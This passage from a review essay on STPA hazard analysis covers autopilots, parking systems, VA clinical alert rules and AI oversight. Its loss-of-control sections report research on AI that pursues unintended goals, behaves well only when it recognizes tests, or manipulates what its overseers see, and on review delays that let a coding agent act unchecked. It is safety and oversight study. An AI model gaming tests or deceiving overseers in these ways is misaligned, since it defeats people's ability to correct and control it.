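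Before adding detail, the analyst looks for solutions to these broad scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. In the Class 1 scenario, the touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts down the engines anyway. An engineer can require the software to keep the engines on unless there is an active landing signal, without first working out why the computer would do this. According to Thomas, the real software lacked that requirement. He knew the cause of the crash when he chose the example, but the approach is sensible because there is less need to explain every scenario in a class if a safeguard that is easy to add prevents them all.

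When the broad scenarios are not enough, the analyst refines them. The quick way is to ask experts on the system why the controller would do this. Thomas reports that on one real project this took less than 15 minutes for one scenario. The more rigorous way is to go through a generic model of a controller, which has five internal parts:

- **Responsibilities:** what the controller is supposed to achieve.
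- **Interpretation:** how it uses information to update its beliefs.
- **Beliefs:** its process model.
- **Decision making:** how it chooses an action.
- **Current state:** the mode or condition it is in, such as a backup mode after a failure.

The analyst also considers other inputs, including conflicting information and commands from other controllers.

Three of these parts closely resemble parts of the 2017 human model. Interpretation corresponds to the mental model update, beliefs to the mental model, and decision making to control action selection. Thomas now applies them to software and organizations as well as people, so an analyst can ask how a flight computer might misinterpret a sensor, just as they would ask how a pilot might misread a display.

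The generic model might have helped an analyst find the change of flight law in the Air France example. Anyone who applied it to the Airbus's flight computers would have to consider their current state, and would probably come across alternate law. The analyst could then ask whether the pilots would know about the change. The model's drawback for human controllers is that it puts all beliefs in one box. An analyst who wants to separate beliefs about the machine's state, its behavior and the environment has to bring that distinction back from Engineering for Humans.

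Thomas also lists ways in which a controller could come to hold a false belief. They follow the same four types as UCAs. He leaves blanks for the details, which examples from parking and Asiana 214 can fill:

- **The belief does not change when it should, or is a default that feedback has not yet corrected.** A driver who turns off APA by grabbing the wheel still believes that it is on.
- **Information changes the belief to a false one.** The Asiana pilot heard "okay" and believed that both flight directors were off.
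- **The belief changes too early or too late.** The Asiana instructor was slow to notice the low airspeed.
- **The controller stops updating the belief too soon, or keeps updating it for too long.** A driver checks for pedestrians once and stops looking before the car moves.

The list makes the analyst consider timing, which is easy to overlook. It has no obvious place for forgetting, where a person loses a correct belief without receiving new information.

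Thomas says the new method gives analysts more guidance, involves less repetition, works better on very complex systems and depends less on who is doing the analysis. Its rules also make it slower to teach, and he isn't sure whether it takes longer to perform. These are his own observations. He lists 14 projects from 2016 to 2024, including Cabosky's thesis and work at Google and Qualcomm, and reports that the new method found previously overlooked scenarios in every one. That is encouraging, but as with Thornberry's categories, any second analysis might have found more scenarios. He gives no figures on how often separate analysts agreed to back up his claim about consistency.

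Another claimed advantage is that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof might show that the four classes cover every part of the loop, but not that the analyst had thought of every cause within a class. Thomas's lists of common causes end with "Etc.", so they are not meant to be complete.

### Guidance for analysts without human-factors training

Even with a better structure, an engineer may not know enough about people to fill it in. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that analysts without human-factors training may miss important scenarios, and that few engineers have this training. Engineers often think they can spot such problems because they are human. Harrington's MIT thesis, which Leveson supervised, adapts Thomas's generic controller for people and adds 113 scenario templates. France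 had concentrated on the operator, but Harrington also covers managers and regulators.

Harrington changes three parts of the model. Interpretation becomes information processing, because people choose what to attend to and cannot take in everything. The process model becomes a mental model, shaped by experience and training. Current state becomes current goal, because Harrington argues that people have only two states, conscious and unconscious, and respond differently mainly because their goals differ. The last change seems a mistake, since an exhausted pilot and a rested one may have the same goal and still respond differently, and "current state" was a natural place to record that. Basnight did not study workload, stress or fatigue closely either.

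To try out the templates, Harrington took a UCA in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts too late against the maker of a faulty home medical test. One template describes a controller whose mental model was accurate until the system changed. Harrington used it to write a scenario in which patients share tricks for getting the result they want, while the FDA has no feedback about how people use the tests. An engineer thinking only about faulty equipment could easily miss this scenario.

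The templates still need an expert's judgment. Filling in the names in one of them produces a prompt that the manufacturer may not have impressed on the FDA how important it was to act against the manufacturer, which appears to reverse the roles. Harrington acknowledges that the number of templates is also a problem. The most automated parking design had 44 driver UCAs, which would produce 4,972 prompts. Harrington suggests a tool to select the relevant ones. Until such a tool exists, Thomas's argument for simplicity has some force, because an engineer facing thousands of prompts is likely to skim them.

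Harrington developed 11 scenarios for the FDA's late action, in addition to six from an earlier study, but says this comparison was "not a rigorous validation method". Harrington suggests that a better test would be to give the same system to two similar groups and have only one use the new process. Such a trial could also measure how much analysts within each group agreed and how long they took.

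### Poor analyses

STPA can produce poor results when people apply it badly. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe an audit of a government-funded STPA project that had run for years without producing what its sponsor expected. Talented, experienced engineers had been analyzing an important information system. The auditors compared their work with SAE J3307, a March 2025 industry standard that defines what an organization must do to claim that it has performed STPA.

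Of the 70 items on the auditors' worksheet, 57 scored zero, meaning the team had not addressed them. Ten scored one, one scored two, and none received the top score of three. The other two did not apply. The team had used STPA's terminology but had not done most of the required activities. Thomas and Young acknowledge that the standard did not exist until March 2025, which makes the scores a harsh way to judge earlier work. They blame the poor results mainly on the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for carrying out the analysis.

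The audit complicates the case for simplicity, because an easily understood model does not ensure proper use if talented engineers can work on STPA for years and miss most of its steps. Thomas and Young say a successful project starts with two to five days of training and has a facilitator. For high-consequence projects, they also recommend certified practitioners and formal approval by a lead STPA engineer. The advice is plausible, though Thomas lists facilitating such projects among his areas of expertise.

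The audit gave the sponsor an explanation other than "STPA doesn't work". But it covered only one project, and it measured whether the team had followed the method, not how many hazards they had missed. To find out whether following the method more closely produces safer designs, researchers would need to compare the standard's scores with problems that later appeared in testing or use.

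## What does this approach offer people who supervise AI?

The parking systems and autopilots in the earlier examples follow rules that engineers wrote. A neural network learns its behavior from data or practice, so its supervisor has no complete set of rules to consult. Thomas's most direct work on supervising such a system concerns a military drone.

### A drone flown by neural networks

In July 2023, a US Air Force squadron flew a large uncrewed aircraft controlled by neural networks. Developers had trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and receives rewards for good results. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the hazard analysis done before the flight.

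They treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it were sufficient, rather than trying to predict what the agents would do. The safeguards included limits on the size of each command, an automatic cutoff if the aircraft left a set range of speeds and altitudes, and a remote pilot who could disable the agent.

The analysis found weaknesses in all three. The limits applied to each command separately, so the agent could still combine commands dangerously or make the aircraft swing back and forth more and more widely. Testers could not easily change the cutoff's settings, so they could not test it without flying to the real limits. The remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control when it was, probably because the agent had to request control and the flight computer had to consent.

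This last problem could cause mode confusion much like that on Asiana 214. A remote pilot who sees that autonomy mode is on might wait for the agent to correct a descent even though the agent is not flying the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas recommend showing the pilot the agent's status unambiguously. Engineers can do this without understanding how the neural network makes decisions.

The autonomy operator, another member of the test team, seems to have had a display showing whether the agent was in control. The remote pilot could have asked the operator, but on Asiana 214 a spoken "okay" left the pilot with a false belief about a switch he couldn't see.

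The analysis took three sessions totaling 11 days, including training. Bowers and Thomas judged it effective at finding new hazards, though they did not compare it with the squadron's usual safety review. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so some of the problems needed what they call "band-aids", such as extra test procedures.

Their slides also include an example based on the X-47B, a drone that can land on an aircraft carrier. The drone is low on fuel, and its software aborts the landing because it infers a strong crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude. The remote operator has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, so expects the drone to land. The operator may then request another landing, which the software will also abort, before ordering a forced landing too late.

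The software's conclusion and the operator's are both reasonable, but they are based on different information. Showing the operator the software's estimate of the crosswind would reveal the disagreement. This is harder with a neural network, which may have no stored value for crosswind that engineers can find and display.

Thomas's other work on AI has less to do with supervision. His 2018 talk in Norway included a student project on Tesla Autopilot by Diogo Castilho and Megan France. Thomas shows one unsafe control action by the driver (overriding the steering unsafely while Autopilot is engaged) and one by the software (not braking adequately for an obstacle). *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) describes giving the chatbot the *STPA Handbook* and asking it to analyze a generic satellite, so the AI was doing the hazard analysis rather than being its subject.

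### Doctors, nurses and 4,000 alert rules

*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed study of people working with automated advice. It examines software that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses in providing medical care to former members of the military. The software checks patients' records against about 4,000 rules and alerts clinicians to problems such as drugs that interact badly.

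Like people who supervise AI, users of this software have to decide when to rely on advice without seeing how the computer produced it. The software is not AI in the sense of a system that learns, because people write its rules.

The control structure has several layers. Councils of clinicians request new rules. A health IT team decides which are feasible, then writes and maintains them. The software applies the rules and shows alerts to clinicians as they treat patients. The software's vendor supplies about a third of the rules ready-made.

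Thomas and colleagues identified unsafe control actions throughout this structure, including:

- The software gives no alert when its server is overloaded.
- The software recommends the wrong dose when someone types a decimal without a zero in front.
- A clinician gives a treatment that is known to interact badly with the patient's condition.
- A clinician records information in a form that the rules cannot use, such as a medicine typed into free text.

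Some of the scenarios behind these actions involve false beliefs about what the software does. A clinician may think it checks every medicine a patient takes, but it may check only those prescribed at that VA hospital. It may also fail to compare two drugs in the same order. In either case the clinician sees no alert, just as they would if the software had checked the drugs and found no problem.

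In other scenarios the software gives a correct warning and the clinician dismisses it. Alerts appear constantly, and a warning about a serious interaction may look the same as one about something trivial. Clinicians who have seen many incorrect alerts may also stop trusting the system. Adding more warnings could make this worse.

The people who maintain the rules have too little feedback as well. They usually learn that a rule is broken when a clinician chooses to report it, but a clinician is unlikely to report an alert that should have appeared and didn't. Detailed logs disappear after 30 days. When the VA investigates harm to a patient, the team does not receive the findings, even if a rule caused the harm.

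Some data exists, but nobody is responsible for using it. For example, clinicians override about 90% of alerts. That figure includes messages whose only button is "OK", so it does not show how often they reject useful advice.

The three or four people who manage the rules at the VA have no capacity to check whether the rules remain clinically useful. Nobody else has that job, but many groups assume the health IT team is responsible for every aspect of the rules. The same thing could easily happen with an AI system if its users assume the developers are monitoring its mistakes, while the developers rely on users to report them.

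Thomas and colleagues recommend making someone formally responsible for the rules, including monitoring their effects and updating them when medical guidelines change. They also recommend hazard and human-factors analyses, more staff, better communication with the vendor, and using investigations of patient harm to improve the rules.

Many of the scenarios came from interviews with experts, which makes them credible as descriptions of real problems, but the study did not measure how often each one happens or whether the recommendations work. It used basic STPA with Thomas's four classes of scenario. Adding Engineering for Humans might have helped separate clinicians who misunderstand what the software checks from those who understand it but have learned to ignore its alerts. The first group needs to know the limits of the checks, and the second needs fewer and better alerts.

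### Losing control of an AI system

Researchers outside Thomas's laboratory have used STPA to study loss of control, the risk that people become unable to direct or stop an AI system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, considered a human controller in charge of a system containing AI. They describe six false beliefs the controller might hold:

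- The AI's training rewarded the behavior its designers wanted, when it actually rewarded something slightly different.
- The AI has adopted the goal it was trained on, when it has learned another one.
- Tests have shown that the AI is safe, when it behaved well only because it recognized the tests.
- The AI is less capable than it really is.
- The AI is more capable than it really is.
- The AI's training still suits the conditions in which it is working, when those conditions have changed.

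Most of these are beliefs about behavior, and the last also concerns the environment. None is about the AI's present state, such as which version is running or what it has permission to do. Barrett and colleagues list updates among the things a controller might misunderstand, but they don't develop a scenario about an update. Engineering for Humans would have prompted an analyst to consider state separately. The drone example shows why this is useful, since the pilot's uncertainty about who was flying was unrelated to the AI's goals.

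The third belief is harder for Thomas's approach to address, because the approach often corrects a false belief by providing more feedback. A faulty parking sensor works no better during a test. But if an AI system can recognize tests and behave differently during them, more tests of the same kind will make the controller more confident in a false belief. Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI that manipulates the information its controller receives.

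The approach also covers cases where the controller's beliefs are correct. Managers may know that they should shut an AI system down but refuse because their organization depends on it. This resembles the driver who knows about the obstacle and still does not brake, though better feedback would help even less here. The organization would need a way to keep working without the AI.

Barrett and colleagues tried their framework on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to apply, but they did not compare it with other methods. They used basic STPA, and in their acknowledgments they thank Thomas only for permission to use pictures from the *Handbook*.

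In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose a more familiar setting, an AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based this generic company on public documents. One unsafe control action they found is the safety team shutting down the agent after it has produced something harmful. The team may have received the warning late, or its own procedures may have taken too long.

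Reviewers at the company described see only a few dozen cases a week, and about 30 minutes pass between the end of an agent's session and a human review of any suspicious activity. A reviewer could therefore correctly work out what the agent did and still be too late to stop it.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed. Two of the findings concern overseers' beliefs. An engineer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may look for confirmation of the explanation instead of judging the code independently. When the agent's model is replaced, the company's monitoring may still be set up for the old model's behavior.

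Basic STPA can accommodate both findings, and the team used it to identify excessive trust in automation as a cause of unsafe actions. Engineering for Humans might have led them more directly to the problem with explanations, because it has analysts examine how a person's expectations affect what they notice. The team used only the basic method, so they did not test this.

A third analysis examined companies' published safety frameworks and related documents. It found that a named executive could authorize the use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but the documents did not name anyone with the authority to restrict its use later. Such a person may exist, but an overseer who sees a problem needs to know who can act on it.

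Carlucci and colleagues had no access to operational data and did not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice. They also used a language model to generate candidate STPA scenarios and to help look for patterns in the FRAM analysis. Their findings are best treated as predictions for AI companies to check against their own records.

### An illustration: approving an AI agent's work

An invented example shows how an analyst might apply the three kinds of belief from Engineering for Humans to an AI agent. Suppose the agent proposes to delete some old data, and an engineer has to approve the command before it runs. The unsafe control action would be the engineer approving the deletion when the agent is connected to the live database, the agent has not checked whether other programs use the data, and the company's billing program still needs it.

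| Kind of belief | What the engineer wrongly believes | Why | Feedback that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The agent is connected to a test copy of the database | It was using the test copy that morning | The approval screen shows which database the command will change |
| Behavior | The agent checks other programs before proposing a deletion | The previous version always did | The screen lists the checks that the agent has actually run |
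| Environment | No other program uses the data | The billing team started using it last week | The database shows which programs have recently read the data |

Each belief is false in the context of the unsafe control action, which avoids the mismatch in the parking example. The feedback should come from the database and the computer's own logs, because if the agent wrote the summary, one mistake could produce both the bad command and a reassuring description of it.

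The engineer might also know all the facts and approve the deletion anyway, perhaps because 50 more requests are waiting or because they expect to restore the data from a backup. Another warning would be little help to an engineer in a hurry. The company could instead set the database to block the deletion of data that a program has recently used, or to keep deleted data for a month. Either change would make the mistake less harmful, as the Audi does by applying its own parking brake.

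### When the machine keeps changing

The example also shows why the approach is harder to apply to AI than to cars and aircraft. Thomas could list the five ways the Boeing 777's autothrottle can leave HOLD, and an analyst could check a pilot's beliefs against that list. No such list exists for an AI agent that writes software. The agent may check other programs in 99 cases out of 100. An engineer who believes that it usually checks them is right, but that belief will not help in the remaining case.

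Analysts who treat the agent as a black box, as Bowers and Thomas did with the drone, don't have to predict its behavior. They assume that it might skip the check and ask how anyone would notice. This worked reasonably well for an aircraft because the agent controlled only a few things, and engineers could set limits on speed and altitude. A coding agent can do far more, and it is hard to define a safe range for every program it might write. Guarding against everything it could do might also make it too slow to be useful.

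The approach is easier to apply to a supervisor's beliefs about the agent's current state. A company knows which model it is running, which tools the agent can use and which database the agent is connected to, and can show the supervisor these facts.

Changes between versions cause trouble even for a supervisor who learned the old version well. In the illustration, the engineer's experience was accurate until the company replaced the model. Engineering for Humans lists past experience as a source of false beliefs, but an analysis done once, before a system is built, cannot cover every later version.

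The VA has had similar trouble with software that doesn't learn. It is several versions behind on some of the vendor's rules because the vendor doesn't reliably announce updates. Changes to the names and codes of medical orders have also stopped some rules from working. Written rules let an engineer look up what a rule is supposed to do, but they are not enough to keep people's beliefs current.

Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing changes. Together with the VA report's advice on ownership, this suggests that the company in the illustration could write down every belief about the agent that safety depends on, including "it checks other programs before proposing a deletion". One person would be responsible for testing each belief whenever the model, its instructions or its tools changed, and for telling the engineers if a result changed. The tests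 would still cover only a sample of situations, and an AI that recognized the tests could pass them without being safe.

Some of the evidence for doing the original analysis comes from outside AI. MIT's publication list describes a 2022 study by Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas that compared STPA with HAZOP, a hazard analysis method standard in the chemical and process industries. Separate expert teams applied the two methods to a real system without knowing that flaws in it had already caused harmful events. The STPA results included dangerous behavior by people and automation that HAZOP had missed, and recommendations that would have prevented the events.

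Because the teams did not know about the flaws, this comparison is better evidence of foresight than the Air France example or the analysis of the 777's autopilot. But it is only one comparison on one system, and Thomas was among the researchers. The system's flaws also stayed the same while the teams looked for them, whereas an AI agent could acquire new flaws with its next update.
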